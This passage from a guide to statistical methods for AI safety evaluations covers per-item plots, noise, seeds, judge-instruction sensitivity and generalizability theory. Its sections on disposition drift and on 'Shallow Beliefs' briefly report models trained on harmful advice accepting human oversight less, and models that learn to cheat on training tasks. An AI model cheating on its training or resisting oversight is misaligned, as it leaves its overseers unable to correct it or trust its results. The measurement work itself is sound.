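Rates must lie between 0% and 100%, which also limits where items can appear on a difference plot. If an item's rates in the two conditions average 5%, they can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The possible positions therefore form a diamond that narrows to a single point at averages of 0% and 100%.

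### One response per item

When each item has one pass-or-fail response per condition, the points in a scatter plot can take only four positions. The 500 requests in the running example would appear as four dots, one covering 430 requests. Some researchers add jitter, a small random offset that separates overlapping points, but readers would then have to estimate how many points are in each cluster, whereas a two-by-two table gives the exact counts.

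Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, provides the numbers for such a table. Kaya compressed several small chat models from 16 bits per weight to 4 and sent the same 400 jailbreak prompts to both versions. The compliance rate of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 prompts changing in one direction and 13 in the other. Those figures determine all four cells:

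| | Complied after compression | Did not comply after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Complied before | 126 | 54 |
| Did not comply before | 13 | 207 |

The compressed model was not simply safer, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

Overplotting, in which points hide other points, remains a problem even with more responses per item. Ten responses per item in each condition allow 121 positions, but in many safety tests most items are at or near zero in both conditions. A circle at each position, with its area proportional to the number of items there, shows how many items overlap. Jitter also works if the caption mentions it and the offsets are too small to move a point across the diagonal.

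### Patterns to look for

Suppose an intervention lowers the average harmful rate on 100 items by 6 points. Every item could have fallen by 6 points, or eight items could have fallen by 75 points while the other 92 stayed the same. The plots separate these cases and two others:

| Pattern | Before-and-after scatter | Ranked plot |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | Points lie along a line parallel to the diagonal | All bars have a similar height |
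| A few items carry the effect | Most points lie on the diagonal and a few lie far below it | A few tall bars, then bars near zero |
| Gains and losses cancel | Points lie well away from the diagonal on both sides | Tall bars of opposite sign at the two ends |
| Ceiling or floor | Points crowd into one corner | Nearly all bars are near zero |

If a few items account for most of the effect, the developer should read them. They may share a topic, in which case a new test with fewer requests on that topic would show a smaller improvement. Safety data rarely shift by the same amount on every item, because an item that starts at 0% cannot fall.

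An average over several models can also hide opposite changes, as in Gringras's sycophancy results. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refused 250 safe prompts. Across the models, the refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But it rose by 22.4 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two other models also changed significantly, one in each direction. A scatter plot of several models therefore needs a different color or, better, a separate panel for each model.

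Kaplan's study of disposition drift (changes in a model's tendencies after further training) shows a ceiling effect. One of its judges graded replies from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned). When the Qwen model reasoned before answering, 97% of the replies from the version trained on correct medical advice scored 7, and the version trained on 75% harmful advice averaged only 0.02 lower. Without reasoning, the gap was 1.74.

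A scatter plot of the first comparison would show almost every point in the top right corner. Readers could not tell from it whether the harmful training had little effect or the questions were too easy to show an effect. Kaplan argues that this ceiling explains only part of the result, since a drop as large as the one without reasoning would have been visible, but still advises writing questions on which the model does not start at the top or bottom of the scale. Harmful-response rates have the equivalent problem at the floor, because a model that already refuses everything cannot improve.

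### Steering vectors that push some items the wrong way

Some of the clearest per-item results come from steering vectors, which researchers use to change a model's behavior without retraining it. They record the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) for answers that show a desired behavior and for answers that don't. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets. Adding it to the activations while the model runs should make the behavior more likely.

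Early work on steering vectors mostly reported the average effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at each question separately, using 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they calculated the log-odds of the wanted answer over the unwanted one at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line through the results. A negative slope means the vector pushed the model away from the wanted answer.

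When each question's slope was plotted, some datasets had a single cluster around a positive value, though with a wide spread. Others had two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, almost half the questions had slopes in the wrong direction.

The plots also helped them find a likely cause. They had randomized whether the wanted answer was option A or B, and Yes or No where that applied, so the vector should not have favored either label. But in some datasets these labels explained much of the variation between questions, which suggests that the vector partly encoded the label instead of the behavior. In other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained. Coloring the points by such features is an easy way to look for this problem in any per-item plot.

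Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed this up with Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets. They compared the log-odds with and without steering on 500 test questions per dataset, using vectors built from seven kinds of prompt. All seven kinds helped on average, but the log-odds moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and on 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. This happened less often when the activation differences in the training examples pointed in similar directions, so a developer can partly predict which behaviors will steer badly.

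Calculating the log-odds involves no random choice of words, so these wrong-way movements are not sampling noise. They may not matter much in practice. A drop in the wanted answer's probability from 95% to 93% counts as a wrong-way movement, although the model would still almost always give that answer. The evidence is also limited to multiple-choice questions and old models. A later thesis, Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the same 36 datasets and Llama 2 model, so it does not show whether newer models respond similarly.

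### Noise that looks like varied effects

Most safety tests sample whole responses, so these plots also show chance changes like those between two runs of model B. Suppose a researcher collects ten responses to each of model B's 200 requests in two separate runs, and every request has a true compliance rate of 10%. About 62 requests should have the same number of compliant responses in both runs. About 69 will appear to improve and 69 to get worse, with about 24 in each group moving by at least 20 percentage points. A ranked plot would seem to show an intervention that strongly helped some requests and harmed others, although nothing had changed. Sorting strengthens this impression by putting the most extreme results at the two ends.

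The remedy is a null comparison, in which the researcher runs the unchanged model twice, with the same number of responses per item, and plots one run against the other in the same format as the real comparison. If the two plots have a similar spread, there is no good evidence that the intervention affected some items more than others, even if it changed the average.

Subtracting the variances gives an estimate of how much the real effects vary from item to item. For model B, the differences between the two runs have a standard deviation of 13.4 points. If the differences between the conditions have a standard deviation of 18 points, the real effects have a standard deviation of about √(18² − 13.4²), or 12 points. Noise depends on the rate, so it is better to run a null comparison for both versions of the model and average the two variances.

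Kaplan ran null comparisons for 40 configurations, each a model with particular training and settings, and reported the results as numbers without per-item plots. Each configuration answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points over the 40 configurations. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance, which is good evidence that the intervals have about the right width.

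Kaplan also estimated the sources of variation between paired replies in six comparisons. The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%, the scorer for 2% to 16%, and real differences in how the training affected different questions for only 0% to 25%. A plot of single replies would therefore show mostly noise. Averaging all 12 replies to a question (six wordings, two samples each) removes much of that noise, so 30 averaged points would be more informative than 360 single ones.

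Running the model twice does not always give a useful null, because a rerun may produce identical text under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). When Kaya regenerated 100 responses from each of two models with greedy decoding, all 200 matched the originals exactly.

Kaya therefore used an 8-bit version of each model as the null, since such mild compression barely changes a model's predictions. In a test where many responses were borderline, 8-bit compression still changed the verdict on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts for the three models, but no model's overall rate changed significantly. For Llama, that means about 57 of 562 prompts, split roughly 32 to 25. The 54-to-13 split after 4-bit compression, on the 400 jailbreak prompts, is far more lopsided. On those 400 prompts, the 8-bit version's compliance rate was only 1.3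 points below the original's, with an interval that included zero.

### Items picked for a bad baseline

A developer who picks the requests with the worst first scores, like the 60 failed requests in the running example, will see some improvement by chance alone. This effect is called regression to the mean, and Francis Galton described it when he found that tall parents have children who are on average shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* attributes it to random error combined with extreme scores.

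The effect can be large, as with Model B. In the first run, about 14 of its 200 requests should each get three or more harmful responses out of ten, with an average harmful rate of 32%. In the second run, the same 14 should average 10%. In a scatter plot of only these requests, nearly all the points would fall below the diagonal, which would look like a 22-point improvement.

The effect also works in the other direction. About 70 of the requests should get no harmful responses in the first run but average 10% harmful responses in the second, as if the model had become less safe. *Regressive research*, which criticizes psychologists for selecting participants after seeing their scores, gives an example with two correlated measures. The lowest-scoring quarter on one measure averaged 1.28 standard deviations below the mean on that measure, but only 0.35 below on the other.

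Plotting every item avoids the problem. A developer who needs to focus on the worst requests can use one run to choose them and a second run of the same model to measure their baseline. For model B, the second run would give a baseline of 10%, so only a fall below that would count as an improvement. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* similarly suggests repeated measurements before treatment in clinical trials for pain.

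Picking whole groups of items for their large effects exaggerates those effects in the same way. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven aspects of alignment and found no significant change in the overall score after harmful training, but the rate of aligned answers fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 points on acceptance of human oversight. Kaplan chose these two aspects for further study because of those falls, and wrote new questions for both. On the new questions, the rate was 12 points lower for self-interest and only about 3 points lower for oversight than in a version trained on correct advice.

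A measure can also build in this selection by counting only items that started well and got worse. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed the stored calculations that a model reuses while it writes, and reported the share of its original refusals that turned into compliance. A similar calculation for Kaya's 4-bit Llama gives a loss of 5.9% (13 of 220), although the model's compliance fell by 10 points overall. Some of the losses that Xu and colleagues report, such as 90.3% for one Qwen model, are far too large to be an artifact of this selection. Their 15.2% for Mistral 7B is harder to interpret without the number of prompts that changed from compliance to refusal.

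## Repeated runs: sampling seeds, temperature and training seeds

Researchers often report results "over five seeds", which can mean sampling seeds or training seeds. Changing the sampling seed means asking the same model again. A training seed fixes random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, so changing it produces a different model.

A developer who wants to describe how a released model behaves needs repeated responses from that model. But a researcher who claims that a training method makes models safer needs several models trained with it, because a single one may have turned out unusually safe by chance.

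### How often verdicts change between responses

*The Instability of Safety*, which Larsen first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measures how much refusals vary when the model stays the same. Its 876 prompts were harmful requests without jailbreak wording. Each model answered them at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five sampling seeds at each. The flip rate is the share of requests whose responses did not all get the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance).

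| Model | Refusal rate | Flip rate, 5 responses at temperature 0 | Flip rate, 5 responses at temperature 1.0 | Flip rate, all 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Qwen 3 refused most often but also had the highest flip rate over all 20 responses, so a high refusal rate does not guarantee consistent refusals.

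The range of 18% to 28% in the last column overstates how much a typical safety test would change on a rerun. It includes flips across temperatures as well as seeds, while most tests use one temperature. It also includes switches between refusal and partial compliance. The average flip rate over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen treated partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen treated it as compliance.

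Flip rates also rise with the number of responses, because every extra response is another chance to disagree. The three invented models from earlier sections all comply 10% of the time, but their expected flip rates are very different:

| Responses per request | Model A (always complies with 10% of requests) | Model B (complies with every request 10% of the time) | Model C (complies half the time with 20% of requests) |
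|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 41% | 19% |
| 20 | 0% | 88% | 20% |

A paper that reports a flip rate also has to report the number of responses per request, because the rate depends on it. The chance that two responses to the same request disagree, averaged over requests, is easier to compare between papers because it stays the same whatever that number is.

The flips were concentrated in certain topics. On 89.3% of requests for copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the self-harm requests. Larsen assigned topics by keyword, so the groupings are approximate, but the pattern suggests that much of the instability occurs where it is unclear whether the request is harmful.

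Larsen also checked how well a single response predicts the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response agreed with the majority of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, three responses 95.1% and ten 97.8%. With the temperature fixed, and the majority of five responses as the reference, agreement was:

| Temperature | One response | Three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
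| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the sampled responses also helped determine the majority. Larsen recommends one response at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

That advice makes sense for predicting the majority label, but the majority label is a poor measure of rare failures. Model B refuses every request most of the time, and the majority of three responses would be a refusal 97% of the time. The measured compliance rate would then be near 3%, when the true rate is 10%. *RefusalBench* also reduces repeated trials to a majority verdict when it compares 18 frontier models on 141 prompts. Keeping each prompt's refusal rate would preserve the minority responses.

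The judge also causes some flips. On the same Llama responses, the flip rate was 32% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 produced identical text five times for 154 requests, but Claude labeled the five copies inconsistently for nine of those requests.

All four models are small and date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Larsen leaves open whether larger models are as inconsistent, and the newer evidence is indirect. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that decisions changed in 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs across eight models, and that frontier models were more consistent. But its tasks were high-stakes decisions rather than harmful requests, and a rate for pairs will be lower than a rate over 20 responses. Larger models can also be inconsistent, since prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded far more often within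 ten attempts than on the first.

### How many responses to collect

Averaging K responses to each item divides the within-item part of the variance by K:

Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]/K) / n

In Miller's example, the items' long-run scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-item part of the variance is then 1/12 and the within-item part is 1/6, so the variance with K responses per item is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one. Two responses per item reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

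| Responses per item | Variance in Miller's example, relative to one response | Standard error for model C, same 200 requests | Standard error for model C, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 67% | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 50% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| No limit | 33% | 0 points | 1.4 points |

Repeated responses, like extra wordings of a request, add less precision to the overall average than new items do. Four responses to each of model C's 200 requests give a standard error of 1.6 points when generalizing to new requests, while one response to each of 800 requests gives 1.1. Repetition makes sense when good items are scarce or expensive, or when the researcher wants to know each item's failure rate.

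A standard result from survey design balances the two. If preparing an item costs as much as c responses, the most efficient choice is

K = √( c × within-item variance / between-item variance )

For model C, with requests that each cost as much as 20 responses, K is √(20 × 0.05/0.04), or 5.

Repeated responses are particularly useful in paired comparisons. Wang measured noise from items and from responses across many pairs of models and found that responses usually contributed more after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems with about 1,000 responses each, the standard error from responses was about twice that from items. This is plausible because pairing cancels only the difficulty the models share.

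On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one response per problem needs a gap of about 12 points to be significant. Pairing alone lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing while averaging over several responses per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

Wang's data come from tests of ability, but most of the variation in paired replies to Kaplan's safety questions also came from the models' randomness. Suppose that randomness caused 80% of the variance in the earlier example of 500 requests tested before and after an intervention. Sampling five responses per request in each condition would then reduce the paired standard error from 1.18 to 0.71 points.

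With few responses per item, a researcher also has to correct the estimate of how much the items differ. Model B has the same compliance rate on every request, but averages of five responses would still vary from request to request, with a variance of 0.018. Wang's correction subtracts the part of the variance that comes from the responses. Without it, estimates of the paired item variance on MATH500 were off by about 70% with five responses per question, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

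### Why a lower temperature is no substitute

Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for averaging repeated responses, unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of the test. Lowering it makes responses more alike, but it can also increase the variance between items. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and at temperature 1 its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives the more likely answer, so every question scores either 0 or 1, and the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of one response at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature gains no precision, and averaging repeated responses can no longer reduce the error.

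Temperature can also change the average. If the chances run from one third to 1 instead, the expected score rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% at temperature zero. The error could be worse in a safety test. If model B chose between refusing and complying with a single token, its measured compliance rate at temperature zero would be 0%, even though it complies 10% of the time in use. Full responses involve many tokens, so the effect is harder to predict. In Larsen's data, the compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, possibly because some responses were too incoherent to count as compliance.

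Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. The total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from responses at 0.8 and from items at 0.2.

Even temperature zero does not guarantee repeatable results. In Larsen's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, scored the same unmodified questions twice with greedy decoding, and 7.5% of the answers flipped. They attribute the flips to how the software groups inputs and orders its arithmetic. Kaya's 200 regenerated responses all matched exactly, so the amount of variation depends on the setup.

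A safety test should therefore use the temperature at which people will run the model, and the paper should state that temperature. For multiple-choice questions, a better way to remove response noise is to score the probability the model assigns to each answer. Miller recommends this whenever the model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

### Average rate, any of k and all of k

Once each item has several responses, a researcher can summarize them in ways that answer different safety questions. Here are the results for the three invented models with k = 5:

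| Measure | Safety question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful rate | How often does someone who asks once get a harmful response? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful in any of 5 tries | What share of requests can a persistent user get answered? | 10% | 41% | 19% |
| Safe in all 5 tries | On what share of requests does the model hold up every time? | 90% | 59% | 81% |
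| Harmful in all 5 tries | What share of requests fails dependably? | 10% | 0.001% | 0.6% |

The second and third rows add up to 100%, so a paper needs to report only one of them. The last row helps developers find specific requests to fix. In tests of ability, researchers call success in at least one of k tries pass@k and success in all k tries pass^k.

Wang argues that when someone can reliably check answers, success in any of many tries is more meaningful than the average. This applies to an attacker who can tell whether an answer works. For an agent that works unattended, the all-of-k measure, which counts success only if all k runs succeed, matters more. An agent that follows its safety rules on 95% of runs has only a 36% chance of following them every time it repeats a job 20 times.

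These measures have to be calculated for each item and then averaged. Putting an overall rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 41% for all three models, which is right only for model B. Putting an item's observed rate into the same formula is also biased downwards. If h of m responses to an item were harmful, an unbiased estimate for k tries is

1 − C(m − h, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from m. With two harmful responses out of ten and k = 5, this gives 78%, while the simpler formula gives 67%. The estimate only works for k up to m, so a test with five responses per item cannot say what happens after 50 tries without further assumptions.

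Larsen reports the expected number of tries until the first full compliance, with a median of two. That median covers only the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant response, or 13% of the 3,504 tested. It gives little information about the other 87%, which had no compliant responses.

### Consistency in agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it.

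Agents often solved a task in some runs but not others, which produced a gap between pass@k and pass^k. Newer models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The agents chose similar kinds of actions across runs but often in a different order, which makes their behavior harder to audit.

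Their consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, is too high with only five runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2. Scores from different numbers of runs therefore cannot be compared without correcting for this bias. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, so the score should be reported with the success rate.

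The study covers ordinary tasks rather than attacks and uses one agent design per benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in use. Some of the same researchers, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), urged NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to ask for each task's variance across runs.

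### Training seeds

Sampling more responses from a model doesn't show how it would have turned out if its training had gone slightly differently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, although sampling at temperature 0.7 added to the variation. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect but not its size.

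The spread also depends on the measure. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The seeds differed by at most 2.3 points in how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, but by up to 8.0 points in how often it refused harmless ones. A small difference in over-refusal between two training methods could easily be due to the seeds.

The effect of a training seed also depends on the stage of training. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 one-billion-parameter models, combining 25 sets of pretraining data with three pretraining seeds and two seeds for the later safety training. They collected 20 responses per prompt. Changing only the safety-training seed barely affected which prompts a model failed to refuse. The correlation between the prompts' non-refusal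 rates was 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation to 0.811.

The data accounted for 49% of the variance between models in the average non-refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the later seed for 19%, although the intervals around these shares are wide. A second round of safety training can therefore shift the average while leaving the ranking of the prompts almost unchanged. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run with the same seed on different hardware. The new model was barely more similar to the original than a model trained with a different seed, so recording a training seed does not make the run repeatable.

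#### Why each run should appear in the paper

Suppose a researcher trains five models with the same method, and their attack success rates are 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 42%. A second method gives rates of 9%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 11%. Both average 10%, but the first method usually works well and occasionally fails badly, while the second gives nearly the same result every time. Listing the five rates shows this difference in less space than explaining it would take. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), a study of image recognition, prints its four runs so that readers can tell a uniform shift from an average dominated by one run.

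A t-interval for the average over training runs extends a multiple of the runs' standard deviation on each side:

| Training runs | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |

For three runs with rates of 8%, 9% and 13%, the standard deviation is 2.6 points and the interval is 3.4% to 16.6%. Five runs with the same spread would give an interval about half as wide. The interval assumes that results from different runs follow a bell curve, and three or five runs are too few to confirm that. For the five runs with one at 42%, the interval is −12% to 32%, which is not useful, and the list of results is far more informative.

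Part of the spread between runs comes from sampling the responses rather than from training. If each of the three models gave one response to each of 200 requests, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of 1.6 points or more. The researcher should collect enough responses from each model to make this part small.

#### Counting runs instead of responses

Three models trained with the same method give only three results about that method, even if they produce thousands of responses. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), a study of language model design, therefore uses t-intervals over its three training seeds and never counts resampled test results as extra runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies whether models that learn to cheat on training tasks become more broadly misaligned, pools test results across runs for its main error bars. It acknowledges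 that this can understate the variation between runs, and adds a second analysis that plots each run's score as a dot.

That second analysis used an exact permutation test, which calculates how often randomly reassigning the runs to the two conditions would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With four or five runs per condition, the smallest possible p-value was 0.008, and the main comparisons reached it. With three runs per condition, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, so even perfect separation between the groups would not be significant at the 5% level.

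*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that significance within a single run can be misleading. It trained models with two rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured how strongly the models' behavior depended on their reasoning. With a reward for accuracy, the three results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two.

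A single seed can also create an apparent trend. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error rate of one series of models fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, but three fresh seeds at each size gave averages between 3.97% and 4.07%, with no trend. The results on individual test items were more informative, since 18 of the submitted model's 35 errors occurred with every fresh seed at every size, while the other 17 could change with the seed.

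Comparisons between methods have the same weakness. When Singh compressed models with different samples of calibration data, which of two methods was better depended on the sample in five of eight comparisons. Ranking the methods by their average over five samples was steadier, though Singh does not claim that five is enough in general.

#### When one training run is enough

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that using one seed is sometimes defensible. Its example is a measure related to generation speed that varied little between prompts and settings within one run. It rejects single seeds for small accuracy gains and for claims that a method is stable. The exception is reasonable for a quantity that training hardly affects, but small variation within a run does not prove that other runs would agree, as the results in *Why2Speak*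 show. To justify a single seed for refusal rates, a researcher would need evidence from earlier repeated runs.

Measured seed variation can provide a rough threshold for comparing single runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studies speech models, treats a difference between two single runs as larger than seed variation only if it exceeds 2.77 standard deviations of the results across seeds. With a standard deviation of 2.6 points, that is about 7 points. The paper's estimates of the number of seeds needed, based on the spread across six runs, ranged from 1 to 94 depending on the measure, and it describes them as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The number needed also changed by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data, so a threshold from one project may not suit another.

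One training run is enough when the claim concerns only the model it produced. A developer's system card describes the model that people will use, so its safety results need repeated responses but not repeated training. A paper that recommends a training method based on one run makes a broader claim, and it should present the result as a single case if more runs aren't feasible.

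## Ranges over prompt templates, judges and test settings

Even a developer who tests one finished model has to choose a prompt template, a judge and the software that runs the test. Usually several options are equally defensible. If the developer could reasonably have used any of ten templates, five judges and three software setups, the published figure is one of 150 possible figures. Testing more items makes that figure more precise but does not show what the other 149 would have been.

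### How far the setup can move a score

Researchers first documented the problem on capability tests. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites a 2024 paper by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy varied by 76 points when only the prompt formatting changed. Also in 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluations that use several prompts.

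Newer models seem less sensitive to prompts and settings on simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organization Epoch AI, compared how four software libraries run GPQA-Diamond, the science test that NIST also used. Each library had its own prompt template, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This is weak evidence that the settings mattered, because the differences were not statistically significant with only 198 questions, and scores from a single setup varied about as much.

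Scaffolds had larger effects. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A scaffold supplies the agent's tools as well as its prompts, so two scaffolds can differ much more than two templates. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold adequate for comparing models, but recommends the leading commercial products for measuring a model's best performance. A safety team faces the same choice, and a model that behaves well in a simple scaffold may not behave well in the product people use.

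Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, with 17 models and six scaffolds. The leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. After Messing added the variation between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The wider intervals are appropriate for claims about which model is better in general, but are not needed for claims about the models in one named scaffold.

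The choice of hosting company can also affect a model's score. Some companies that host open models returned empty or cut-off responses to Epoch AI, which lowered the models' scores. In a safety test, empty responses could instead make a model look safer, because a judge would probably mark them as safe.

A range should include only setups that measure the same ability. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* found that prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, in opposite directions for different types of task. Those prompts are alternative ways to run one test, so their scores belong in the same range. Removing access to tools lowered the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 74% to 38% on a materials science benchmark, but these two scores don't belong in the same range because a test without tools measures a different ability.

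It is sometimes less clear whether to exclude a template. One of Messing's five templates for a multiple-choice test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off. Messing excluded this template. If the cut-off responses had counted as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance of the average score. The exclusion is reasonable, but readers need to know about it because this one template changes the conclusion so much.

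Scaffolds can alter a test without the researcher noticing. Gringras found that the scaffold that reduced measured safety the most divided each question into subtasks and usually left out the multiple-choice options. The copies of the model working on the subtasks then treated the question as open-ended, so some of the reduction may come from the change of format.

### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

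Safety results also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave six models the same 400 HarmBench requests and collected one response per request from each model at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response 12 times, each time with different instructions but the same definition of harm.

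Half the instructions told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half described the judge as an expert, and half did not. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. The averages and standard deviations below come from the 12 published rates for each model:

| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Average | Standard deviation |
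|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 26.2% | 8.8 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 16.0% | 6.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% | 6.1 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 0.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 1.6 points |

The responses never changed, so the judge's instructions account for the whole spread. Most of the spread came from rewording. Rates for DeepSeek V3 differed by as much as 20.1 points across three wordings with the same structure and description of the judge. The third wording usually gave the highest rates, and Zhang could not explain why it made the judge stricter.

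The effect was concentrated in the 100 copyright requests, where the measured harmful rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4. Larsen's models were also least consistent on copyright. A developer who is mainly worried about chemical weapons would therefore face a much smaller range than the 24 points for DeepSeek V3.

Two models can differ consistently even when their ranges overlap. DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all 12 sets of instructions, although their ranges overlap. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are harder to separate, because GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine sets, Sonnet had it under two, and they tied under one. As with items, it is better to calculate the difference between models within each setup and then look at those differences.

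Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the instructions give different results but not which results are right. A team with human labels can do better than averaging all 12 by choosing the instructions whose results best match those labels and reporting the others as a check.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a method for working out how much each of these choices contributes to the error in a score. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement, and it became standard in educational testing, where the same essay can get different marks from different examiners. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a "universe" of items, judges and occasions that the researcher might have used. The test is a sample from that universe, and a score is dependable if another sample would have given nearly the same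 result.

The researcher first runs a pilot in which several judges score the same responses under several templates, and estimates how much the scores vary with each choice. Those estimates then predict the error of any other design. If interactions between the choices are small, the variance of a model's average score is roughly

Var(mean) = σ²_item/n_items + σ²_template/n_templates + σ²_judge/n_judges

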